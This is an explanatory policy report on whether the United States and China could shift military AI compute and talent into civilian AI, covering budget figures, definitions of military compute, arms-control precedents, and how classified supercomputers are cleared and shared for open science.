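# Moving military computing power and talent to civilian AI: feasibility and incentives for states

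## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance images, steer drones, plan supply and advise commanders. Much of this software runs on the same kinds of chips that hospitals, universities and companies buy. Governments increasingly treat military AI as a race. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. Peter Quaranto, in an essay for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, objects that a winner-takes-all race will cost enormous sums and could make conflicts and calamities involving AI more likely over time.

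Reallocation is one idea for slowing that race. Rival states would agree to move some of the chips, money and researchers now devoted to military AI into civilian AI, for instance in medicine, energy or basic science, and each would check that the others had done the same. In theory, if they moved at the same pace, no state would fall behind and all would gain civilian capacity. The United States and China are the main parties because they dominate both AI development and geopolitics. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, makes diplomacy between them a priority. Their 2026 understandings do not limit either side's computing power. They include a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, whose official wording appears in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and a promise of "joint guardrails" that came with no details,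 according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

No known agreement in force in early December 2026 reallocates military computing power. The case for one is still an argument, and it has five premises:

1. There is an identifiable body of military compute (roughly, computing power for AI) and of military AI talent, large enough to matter.
2. Those machines and people can do civilian work.
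3. Civilian work would yield more for a country than the military work it replaced.
4. States can come to want the exchange.
5. Each state can detect the others' cheating in time to respond.

"Large enough to matter" can mean large enough to affect the military or large enough to benefit civilians, and a transfer may meet one test without meeting the other. A cluster of chips could be too small, compared with a country's commercial data centres, to make much difference to hospitals and universities, yet still determine how quickly an air force finds its targets. A state that gave it up would make a large military sacrifice for a small civilian gain, which governments tend to refuse to do. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of past weapons limits by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that military value is the most important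 factor in whether states want a limit, and that most successful bans covered weapons that were not particularly effective.

The argument still works without some of its premises. A government that feared a catastrophe could accept the exchange at an economic loss, so it would not matter much whether civilian work yields more. If a government were convinced that civilian research yields more, it could move its own chips and staff unilaterally and without inspectors. Detecting violations becomes essential when states act jointly, because each side's risk then depends on whether the other keeps its word.

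### Compute, training and inference

*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that people use to train and run AI systems, and also the amount of calculation that this equipment delivers. So the word covers both a stock of machines and a flow of work. Engineers measure the flow in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point:

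operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of top speed achieved

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in AI work. Ten thousand of them, running for 90 days at 40 percent of top speed, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. An agreement could transfer the chips themselves or only the operations they perform. An army that lends those 10,000 chips to a health ministry for 90 days reallocates the operations but gets every chip back afterwards.

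*Training* is the process that produces a model. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a sentence or a photograph into an output. Developers run examples through the model, measure how far each output is from the right answer, adjust all the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. *Inference* means running the finished model on new inputs with the parameters fixed. For a language model, this takes roughly two operations per parameter for every word, or fragment of a word, in the output. With 200 billion parameters, an answer of 1,000 fragments takes about 4 × 10^14 operations, so the 90-day job above takes as many operations as about 75 billion such answers.

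Training a large model ties up thousands of closely linked chips on one job for weeks or months, while inference breaks into small jobs that separate machines can handle. If a state moved its forces' training compute to civilian AI, their next model would come later. Moving their inference compute would immediately reduce the number of analysts, pilots and staff officers who could use the current model.

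A hospital and a targeting cell (the team that selects and vets what a force will strike) can use the same chip because it does the same arithmetic for both. A radiology model takes in a scan as a grid of numbers, and the chip multiplies those numbers by the model's parameters, layer after layer, to produce one number, the probability of a tumour. A military model processes a satellite photograph in the same way to produce the probability of a missile launcher. An operator can switch the chip between the two models in minutes by loading different parameters.

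AI is an extreme case of a *dual-use* technology, one with both military and civilian applications. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and point out that civilian engineers do most of the development. They think a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but that states could prohibit some applications if they agreed clearly on which ones and could verify compliance. One difficulty is that soldiers can follow a rule of "no gas", but a rule of "no AI" would lead to disputes over which software counts. A reallocation agreement could avoid those disputes by counting chips, but it would have to define "military". It is not obvious, for example, whether computing is military when an army hospital uses a defence ministry's machines to examine soldiers' scans, or when a commercial firm sells its weather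 forecasts to an air force.

Dual use also helps the proposal at premise 2 but hurts it at premise 5. A chip that can be turned over to medicine in minutes can be turned back just as fast. Analysts call it *breakout* when a state leaves an agreement, openly or in secret, to regain the capability it gave up. The *response window* is the time the other side has to react before the breakout becomes decisive. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in the most advanced AI and finds that the response window shrinks as compute grows during the pause, because a secret project then reaches the frozen frontier sooner. Reallocation would not stop that growth, and might well speed it up if civilian work is the better investment. Close monitoring could restore some of that time. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which surveys proposals for curbing the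 competition, identifies as a key issue whether states would accept as much monitoring as an agreement needs.

### Reduction, conversion, reallocation and limits on use

*Reduction* means having less of a military asset, whatever happens to the savings. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each government could spend the savings on other weapons, and could remove and keep a missile's nuclear device and guidance system before destroying it.

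*Conversion* means making a particular military asset fit for civilian use. For example, the army's biological-weapons laboratories at Fort Detrick, in Maryland, became a centre for cancer research after President Richard Nixon announced the change in 1971.

*Reallocation* means shifting chips, money or people from military to civilian work, whether or not the same physical asset changes use. Money is the simplest case, because Congress can cut one budget line and raise another without any particular factory or laboratory having to change what it does. For example, *De-Militarizing the Federal Budget and Recalibrating the Labor Market*, from the Political Economy Research Institute (PERI) at the University of Massachusetts, includes a plan to redirect ten percent of the US military budget, about $100 billion.

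The same distinctions apply to AI. A defence ministry that switches off a data centre and doesn't reuse it has made a reduction. If it removes the classified data, opens the network and lets cancer researchers in, it has converted the data centre and reallocated the chips. If it cancels an order for chips and the treasury passes the money to a science agency, it has reallocated without converting anything. Only a government that owns its hardware can convert it. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that the US military has asked for money to build data centres it would own. A ministry that rents capacity from a commercial cloud company can only let the contract lapse or transfer it to another ministry.

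One possible destination for reallocated compute is public compute, meaning capacity that a government provides to people who produce public goods. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes schemes that governments around the world are developing, including CalCompute, a public reserve that California legislators proposed.

A *limit on use* restricts what armed forces may do with an asset but moves no resources. The clearest recent example for AI is an understanding between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on 20 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement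 from the talks included it. Both armed forces could follow the rule fully while keeping all their chips and buying more. Bessent made much the same point when he said the understanding had nothing to do with the two countries' competition.

### Arms control

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, an analyst of American foreign policy, deliberately defined *arms control* broadly, as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that serve to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. Lamberth and Scharre use a narrower definition, which does not obviously cover data centres. They limit arms control to agreements between states on the research, development, production, fielding or employment of weapons, including their features, applications and delivery systems.

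Reallocation easily counts as arms control under the wide definition, because rivals would be cooperating partly to make preparing for war cheaper. They would not strictly need a treaty. Lamberth and Scharre count tacit restraint, such as the long reluctance of the United States and the Soviet Union to deploy anti-satellite weapons, among the successes of arms control.

The proposal can be compared with the existing types of arms control that CNAS describes. Non-proliferation agreements keep the underlying technology from spreading. Bans allow the technology but forbid weapons based on it, arms-limitation treaties cap how many weapons a state may have in peacetime, and other rules govern conduct in war. Reallocation is closest to a cap, with an added commitment about where the surplus goes.

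Most current proposals to limit AI do not promise to move the freed resources to civilian use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of operations used in AI training and track chips to verify compliance. The draft aims to halt dangerous advances in AI, and it restricts compute without transferring any from military to civilian use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) comes closer. It proposes studying verifiable limits on the compute used for military AI that would not restrict beneficial AI in other fields. This plan depends on the hypothesis, which still needs research, that compute tracks risk more closely in military systems than in AI generally. Even if the hypothesis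 holds, such a limit would not specify where the spare chips should go.

Other proposals also aim for cooperation but use different mechanisms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime for AI between the United States and China. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* sketches a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics laboratory, which would develop AI for global and civilian uses and in time become the leading player. Such a body could receive reallocated military chips, but states could also set it up with new money and leave their military compute untouched.

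The closest precedent is probably Atoms for Peace, the nuclear programme that President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* describes it as a deal in which nations would accept international oversight and limits on weapons development in return for peaceful nuclear technology and expertise. Most of the countries that accepted had no nuclear weapons to give up, whereas the United States and China would each have to hand over computing hardware that their armed forces already use.

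## What counts as military compute and how much there is

In the broad sense, *military compute* is all the compute that armed forces or intelligence agencies own, reserve or use. It is harder to count than missiles, which armies usually own, because a lot of military computing happens on machines that belong to somebody else. How easily a government could hand over compute depends a great deal on whether its agencies own it, reserve it or only use it.

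*Owned compute* is the chips and data centres that belong to a defence ministry or an intelligence agency, which can therefore convert them.

*Contracted compute* is capacity that the armed forces rent or reserve from companies, so they can give up only the contracts. The Pentagon's main arrangement is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, whose suppliers are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, has also signed a $931 million agreement to supplement its own data centres with commercial cloud capacity.

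*Callable compute* is civilian capacity that a state neither owns nor rents but could take over in a crisis. In the United States, the Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies fill defence orders ahead of others, and China's mobilisation law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property. In principle, callable compute includes every large data centre in either country. An agreement can't move this capacity to civilian work because it is already used for that. It still matters, because the more of it a state can call on, the less the state loses by handing over the machines its forces own.

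The line between owned and contracted compute is blurry. The US Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests money for "government-owned AI infrastructure", but the same programme would also invest in facilities that contractors own and operate. In DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, a Pentagon official describes the new machines as essential to AI throughout the federal government, so a civilian body such as a health agency could also end up using computers that the defence budget paid for.

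### Four hard cases

Counting the hours that military software uses can understate the computing power available to the military in a war. American commanders use the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir, to find and select targets, and the Pentagon wants more than $1.5 billion to widen access to it, according to a summary in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Suppose software like this takes up 2 percent of the hours on a commercial cluster of 10,000 chips. An agreement that counted average use would move 200 chips. But demand for targeting peaks in a war, when the contract may entitle the military to far more than 2 percent. The maximum that the contract allows is probably a better measure, though a state could get round it by signing a smaller contract and relying on its emergency powers for the rest.

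A computer that runs a navy's weather model poses the opposite problem. A rule based on ownership would count all of it as military, even if merchant ships use the same forecasts. The navy could give the computer to a civilian weather service and keep using the forecasts, so the state would get credit for moving a large military machine while losing almost nothing. Governments would have good reason to offer such machines first.

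The American laboratories that design nuclear weapons belong to the Department of Energy, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that other bills fund nuclear weapons programmes. A count of military compute based on the defence bill would therefore miss these laboratories. Counting all their computers would be wrong too, because some are unclassified machines that do open research on subjects such as materials and climate. But weapons scientists may also use those machines to develop methods that they later run on classified ones. An agreement would probably have to name the institutions it covers and then sort their machines one at a time.

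An AI that defends both power grids and military networks is the hardest to classify. It looks for the same kinds of intrusion in both, so none of its computing time can be counted as purely military. If it finds a flaw in a common operating system, the repair protects both hospitals and air bases. Withdrawing it from the armed forces would make little sense, especially as bases often draw their electricity from the public grid. A limit on use, such as a ban on using the model to attack other countries' networks, would work better here than a transfer.

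Ownership, then, is the simplest thing to count, but it can make a weather computer look more important than targeting software.

### The $46 billion request

The most detailed public figures are American. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46.0 billion for a programme called Sovereign AI Infrastructure. Press accounts give different totals, mostly because they describe different parts of the programme. Defence Blog treated a $4.2 billion line as the whole budget, while DefenseScoop wrote about the $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal". The remaining $12.3 billion is for operation and maintenance, according to an attachment to the Department of War's overview.

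| Budget line | Who would spend it | Request | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal (procurement) | Office of the Secretary | $29.5 billion | Secure data centres and the first chips and supercomputers inside them |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure (procurement) | DISA | $4.2 billion | Other equipment that AI systems need |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure (operation and maintenance) | DISA | $12.3 billion | Filling gaps in the infrastructure that supports the programme |
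| Total | | $46.0 billion | |

Federal Budget IQ's *DISA's Expanding Budget* puts DISA's operating funds at $12.4 billion, apparently because it includes a separate $85 million for building repairs.

The AI Arsenal would replace what the Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) calls "scattered clusters" of chips with data centres at several sites, all secure enough to handle the most sensitive intelligence. The wider programme includes a central core for training models, regional centres beside the major military commands in the United States and abroad, and container-sized computers for use in the field. The programme would therefore add capacity for both training and running models.

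The $46 billion is only part of the Pentagon's AI money. Washington Technology's *A $1.5 trillion defense budget* (2026) puts the AI total in the request at $58.5 billion, including $6.8 billion to integrate commercial and in-house AI and $2.2 billion for research. There is also a reported $9 billion for the intelligence agencies, whose detailed budgets are secret. Some AI spending isn't labeled as AI. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) explains that commands mostly buy AI software from their general operating accounts, where it competes with training and maintenance. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells such software and would benefit from a dedicated budget, but the point about accounting seems right. By buying software, a command can gain a lot of AI capability without the Pentagon buying any chips.

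Congress has not approved the $46 billion. The Pentagon requested all of it in a $350 billion package meant to pass through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority without facing a filibuster. This was the second year in a row that the defence request assumed such a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on defence spending, called another reconciliation bill with defence money "really not an option", as MeriTalk reported. In July House Republicans proposed a version with only $60 billion for defence, and the Senate did not vote on one before the midterm elections, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026). In November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was still unsure whether there were enough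 votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*.

By early December the plan was very unlikely to succeed. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the administration was not considering reconciliation for next year, when Democrats will control Congress. He said it was looking at "different vehicles" for the money. Congress also faces a shutdown deadline on 11 December and has not agreed overall spending levels, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. Another stopgap bill would not help the AI Arsenal, because stopgaps continue existing annual spending and, as the Senate Appropriations Committee points out, don't extend programmes funded through reconciliation.

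Congress could still pay for the data centres through the ordinary defence bill. The Senate committee has moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into its version, for priorities including missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Past amounts for AI have been far smaller than $46 billion. The 2025 reconciliation law gave Cyber Command $250 million for AI, according to MeriTalk's *Reconciliation Package Pours Billions Into AI, Cyber Programs*. The Senate committee found that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from that law almost a year later.

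A failed request would not necessarily mean less military AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that without the $350 billion the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap autonomous ones (Smith 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). The failure would be a bigger problem for a reallocation agreement, because much of the owned compute the United States might offer to give up does not exist yet. A president would find it easier to give up planned data centres than working ones, but a rival would have little reason to offer anything in return while Congress is refusing to fund the planned ones anyway.

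### Compared with commercial compute

Even if Congress funded the AI Arsenal in full, it would be small compared with what companies are building. In July 2026, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta expected to make a combined $735–750 billion in capital investments that year, up from the roughly $640 billion they expected in January, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The AI Arsenal's $29.5 billion is about 4 percent of the July figure, and the full $46 billion is about 6 percent. The four companies spent almost $172 billion in the second quarter, and at that rate they would spend $29.5 billion in a little over two weeks.

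The Pentagon's figure covers the fiscal year from October 2026 to September 2027, while the companies' covers calendar 2026. Google and Microsoft have said they will spend more next year, and Platformonomics calls a combined $1 trillion in 2027 plausible, which would reduce the AI Arsenal's share to about 3 percent. The Pentagon's figure is also only a request, and Washington Technology describes the $46 billion as multi-year money, so spending in any single year would be lower.

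But not all of the companies' investment is for AI. Amazon's cloud division, which accounted for about 89 percent of Amazon's capital spending in the second quarter, also does plenty of ordinary computing. Microsoft said that roughly two thirds of its spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, some of which do non-AI work. If two thirds of the four companies' total were for AI, the AI Arsenal's share would be about 6 percent. Accounting changes also affect the totals. Microsoft's guidance fell from $190 billion to about $175 billion in July because it began to classify some data-centre leases differently, although its plans had not changed. After any of these corrections, the AI Arsenal's share is still between 3 and 6 percent.

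Spending is only a rough measure of compute, because prices differ and part of the money pays for buildings. The research group Epoch AI instead counts chips in *H100-equivalents*. It divides a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic (a fast, low-precision kind that AI software often uses) by that of an Nvidia H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit is approximate because actual performance depends on the task.

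Epoch AI estimates that, by this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The companies that develop the best-known models often own very little compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented. Five leading developers together used about 6.1 million.

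The AI Arsenal's budget line does not specify a number of chips, but Google's spending allows a rough estimate. Google put about 60 percent of its second-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and the rest into data centres and networks. If the Pentagon did the same, it would have $17.7 billion for servers. Assuming that each H100-equivalent costs $20,000 to $40,000 installed in a server, that would buy between about 440,000 and 885,000 of them, or 7 to 14 percent of what the five developers used. The low end seems more likely, because secure, reinforced buildings would probably take more than 40 percent of the money. That would still be a lot of compute, since SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers, used about 615,000 H100-equivalents. But the other developers will also add compute while the Pentagon builds. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

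Ownership figures also don't show how much computing power is used for military purposes. Epoch AI attributes rented chips to the cloud company, so it counts capacity that the Pentagon rents from Amazon or Microsoft as belonging to those companies.

### China

There is much less public information about China. Its government publishes total defence spending with little detail, and nothing comparable to the AI Arsenal's budget line. Procurement notices from around 2020 show Chinese military units buying AI systems and chips that American companies had designed. These notices cover only purchases that the armed forces chose to advertise, and they can't be added up to a total stock. Defence Blog writes that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, already use AI tools in intelligence, drone operations and electronic warfare, but gives no figures for the computing power they use.

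The main complication is *military–civil fusion*, the Chinese state's policy of getting companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, staff and facilities. Under such a policy, a university laboratory could run a navy's model on its own chips without any military unit buying or renting anything. American officials cite the policy as a reason to treat chips sold to Chinese companies as potentially military, but the public evidence doesn't fully support that inference. The policy makes civilian machines available to the armed forces, as they are to some degree in the United States. Outsiders can't tell from the policy how many hours of computing the armed forces use, and some companies may do no military work at all.

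Epoch AI's figures don't show how much of China's computing power is military. Its category for China covers chips that it infers were sold to companies based there, mostly Huawei's chips and Nvidia and AMD models designed to comply with American export rules. Epoch AI warns that this "does not mean Chinese government ownership". A chip in the total might belong to a company that works closely with the armed forces, or to one that only recommends videos. The category also leaves out smuggled chips, and Chinese companies can rent capacity in other countries.

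This makes an equal exchange hard to define. If both countries promised to hand over 30 percent of their military compute, American negotiators could point to a budget document. Chinese negotiators could give a small number that covered only machines owned by the armed forces. That number might well be accurate, but it would be a poor measure of the computing those forces can use.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

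American companies can refuse military work on terms they dislike, but the government can push back hard, as a 2026 dispute showed. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that AI suppliers must support "all lawful use cases", which would leave the limits to the law and the department's own rules. President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk. The military and its contractors got 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their networks. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, and the government defended the designation as lawful and necessary for national security. On 12 June Michael said that the department had already moved at least two thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic and would keep two or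 three suppliers from then on, MeriTalk reported.

The government got its way by using its power as a customer, without having to requisition anything. It could do this because other companies were willing to sell. Anthropic had set its restrictions on use itself, and they probably constrained the Pentagon for as long as it depended on Claude. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two restrictions, the outcome might have been quite different.

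Ownership of hardware mattered little in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which is relevant to reallocation. Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google, so the dispute was about a model running largely on other companies' chips. The Pentagon shifted most of its AI work from one supplier to others within months, and it would have been free to do so even under an agreement that closed every data centre it owns.

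### How much an agreement on military-owned machines would touch

The agreement would affect very little compute. The Pentagon's present stock consists largely of the scattered clusters that it wants to replace, and the whole AI Arsenal would add the equivalent of 3 to 6 percent of one year's investment by four companies. The effect on the *military AI advantage* (what one state's armed forces can do with AI that a rival's cannot, or can do only later) is harder to judge. Armed forces use their own machines for work that they are reluctant to put on anyone else's, such as analysing the most secret intelligence, and for computing in the field, where there may be no connection to a distant data centre. Handing over those machines could do harm out of proportion to their number, at least until commercial suppliers built secure replacements. But the underlying models increasingly come from civilian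 developers, who would keep training them on civilian chips. A reasonable guess is that the agreement would affect a few percent of the compute available to the armed forces and a larger, but still minor, part of the advantage. No public data would support a more precise figure.

Equal cuts would also affect the American military less than the Chinese one. The five companies that own 71 percent of the world's AI compute are all American, so if both militaries gave up every machine they owned, the American one could fall back on far more civilian capacity through its existing contracts. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for limits on contracted compute too, and the Pentagon would then be bargaining over its access to the cloud companies it increasingly relies on.

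## Whether military computers can be put to civilian use

An operator can switch a chip from a military model to a medical one in minutes if the same people are allowed to use both. On a classified cluster (a group of linked computers approved for secret data), the same people are usually not allowed to use both. Before cancer researchers could log in, the owner would have to remove the secret data, connect the cluster to an outside network and approve the new users. American laboratories have done most of this before. The work is more tedious than difficult, but it destroys some equipment, and it is unclear what should happen to models trained on secret data.

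### Opening a classified cluster

An owner moving a classified cluster to civilian use would probably start with the storage, which would likely need replacing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, does not let its staff or contractors wipe a drive that held secrets and pass it on. Its *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) requires them either to demagnetise a hard drive and then bend its platters, to shred it into tiny particles, or to burn it at more than 670°C. They must shred or burn solid-state drives, which have no moving parts. Owners of ordinary data have more freedom. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the goal as making data infeasible to recover "for a given level of effort". One method it covers is cryptographic erasure, in which the owner of an encrypted drive deletes the key and keeps the drive.

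Destroying the old drives can take months. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee shreds the drives from its open supercomputers too, to protect its users' data. It needed nine months to destroy about 20,000 drives in 2019 and less than two months for a larger batch in 2024, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024). The mobile shredder it used in 2024 can destroy up to 3,500 drives a day, or 20,000 in six days, so staff presumably spend most of the time on other tasks, such as pulling drives out of racks.

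The memory inside the chips is much easier to clear. AI chips such as the H100 use DRAM to hold the model they are running, and DRAM loses its contents without power. NSA considers DRAM clean after it has been unplugged for an hour, as long as staff disconnect any backup batteries. So the chips, the most expensive part of the cluster, need almost no work to clear.

Firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine, is harder to deal with. It sits in small flash chips on the circuit boards, and flash keeps its contents when the power goes off. A strict reading of the NSA rules would require staff to destroy those chips, which could mean replacing whole boards. NSA advises owners who can't identify a device's memory to ask the manufacturer for a "statement of volatility", a list of the parts that lose their data without power. A security official might then accept that the firmware chips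 never held secret data. The civilian side would also have reason to reinstall the firmware from the manufacturer's copy, since an intelligence agency could have altered the installed version.

Engineers would also have to connect secret clusters to the internet, since these normally have no physical link to it. Some machines already do both classified and unclassified work. American security staff use the term *periods processing* for running one computer at different secrecy levels in turn, clearing it between periods and keeping separate storage for each. Sandia National Laboratories, which helps to design US nuclear weapons, had its Red Storm supercomputer built for this kind of switching. Red Storm, installed in 2004, could go from classified to unclassified work "with the throw of a few switches", according to Sandia's *Sandia-designed supercomputer ranked world's most efficient in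 two of six categories*. Nobody had to move any discs, because the processing cabinets contained none. Operators could also split the processors between the two networks. If designers keep storage and processors apart from the start, conversion can take almost no work in either direction.

Someone also has to approve the machine and its users. DCSA (2020), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's manual for contractors' classified systems, follows the same risk-management framework that federal agencies use. A cluster that changed status would probably need a new assessment under similar rules. Researchers could then log in remotely instead of entering a weapons laboratory, where admitting foreign scientists would be a particular problem.

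Replacing the software is fairly simple for AI, because military and civilian developers mostly use the same open tools, but it is harder on machines designed for physics. *Using El Capitan Systems*, Livermore Computing's course for new users of the supercomputers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, assumes that they can work from a command line and says they may need parallel programming in C or Fortran. Many medical researchers lack these skills, so a health ministry that received such a machine would also need programmers.

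It is unclear whether the models on these computers could be put to civilian use. Clearing a device does not change the classification of the information that was on it, and NSA warns its staff not to confuse the two. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Classification*, only an official with written authority can make an original classification decision, so an engineer alone could not declare a model harmless. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and users can sometimes extract those parts. Officials would therefore probably treat a model as at least as secret as its most sensitive training data.

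If the armed forces handed over a cluster that had trained a model, they would almost certainly keep the model and run it elsewhere. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a single ordinary drive. The military would lose the ability to train a successor on that cluster, but would keep everything the cluster had already produced.

### Which parts are worth converting

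General-purpose chips, power supplies, cooling systems and ordinary buildings convert well to civilian use, and together they account for most of a data centre's cost.

Hardened sites are worse value for civilian users. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon's planned data centres would be "hardened" and accredited for secret intelligence. Reinforced walls and protection against eavesdropping are expensive and of no use to a hospital. A civilian agency would probably prefer to move the chips to a normal data centre, but the armed forces would then still have an empty, powered and accredited building where they could install new chips.

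Chips built into weapons are hardly worth recovering, because even thousands of them would make a very poor data centre. The processor in a small drone may draw a few tens of watts, compared with up to 700 for an H100, and manufacturers often solder it to a board that serves one sensor or motor. The container-sized computers that the Pentagon wants for use in the field are better candidates for reuse, because they could hold standard chips that technicians can remove.

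Classified data is slow to convert to civilian use because the law requires officials to review it before release. Some of it, such as satellite imagery, might be more useful to civilian scientists than military computers. But a government would get no credit for releasing it under an agreement that counted only chips.

### How the weapons laboratories share their supercomputers

The US nuclear weapons laboratories (Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) have repeatedly opened new supercomputers to unclassified science before moving them to classified work. The laboratories answer to the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and use supercomputers to check ageing warheads without underground tests, which the United States ended in 1992.

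Livermore received an IBM machine called Sequoia in early 2012. Its top speed was 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations a second, and that June it ranked as the fastest computer in the world. Scientists used it for open research for about a year. One team simulated the electrical signals in a human heart, and another followed 3.6 trillion particles in a model of the universe, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *DOE researchers advance scientific computing with record-setting simulations*. In April 2013, NNSA dedicated the machine to its weapons programme, as Johnston reported in *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (2013). Vulcan, a smaller related machine of 5 petaflops, remained available for open research.

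The laboratories gave up very little in that first year. The open projects let researchers and IBM's engineers find bugs and tune the machine before the secret work began, and Johnston notes that techniques from the heart simulation were also useful for national security applications. No drives had to be destroyed, because the machine moved from open work to secret work and not the other way. Sequoia did open science at least once more. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *HPC, Simulation, and Data Science*, a team led by the University of Texas simulated the slow churning of the Earth's mantle on the full machine and won a major supercomputing prize in 2015. HPCwire's *Sequoia Decommissioned, Making Room for El Capitan* (2020) reported that Livermore shut Sequoia down on 31 January 2020 to make room for its next machine. Sequoia had been mainly a civilian computer for a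 little over one of its roughly eight years.

Livermore followed a similar pattern with El Capitan, which has a top speed of 2.79 exaflops, about 140 times Sequoia's. It went online in 2024 and was still in testing in January 2025 (Livermore Vine, *The fastest in the world*, 2025). At the end of March it moved "to the closed side" (NNSA, *Quarterly Highlights*, 2025), and weapons designers were soon using it for their annual assessment of the stockpile.

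El Capitan's unclassified companion, Tuolumne, has the same kind of chips. Livermore planned to give it 10 to 15 percent of El Capitan's performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance*. Newswise's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new TOP500 list* reports that the laboratory intended it for open research in fields including drug discovery, climate, materials and fusion. Not all of this is purely civilian, because Livermore's fusion experiments also help its scientists understand nuclear weapons.

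Tuolumne is probably a better model for reallocation than Sequoia's open year. The government bought El Capitan and its smaller related systems under one contract and set aside part of the purchase for open science from the beginning, so there were no secrets to remove. An agreement could raise that share from a tenth to, say, a half. But the United States did this for its own reasons, without asking a rival for anything in return, and the weapons programme still got the world's fastest computer.

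These machines are also small by the standards of commercial AI. Supercomputers' petaflop ratings are for 64-bit arithmetic, so they don't convert directly into H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit arithmetic. El Capitan has a little over 44,000 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so it amounts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents.

### The COVID-19 consortium

In March 2020 the US government and a group of companies and universities lent computing time to medical researchers. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022) describe in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* how they set this up in about a week. IBM proposed the idea to the White House on 17 March, and the website opened on 23 March. The first researchers applied the next day, and the first project started on 26 March. The founding members offered more than 300 petaflops, and within months 43 members were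 offering more than 600, including over 50,000 graphics processors. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia all took part. The Department of Energy put the commercial cost of the resources at more than $1 billion when they totalled 483 petaflops.

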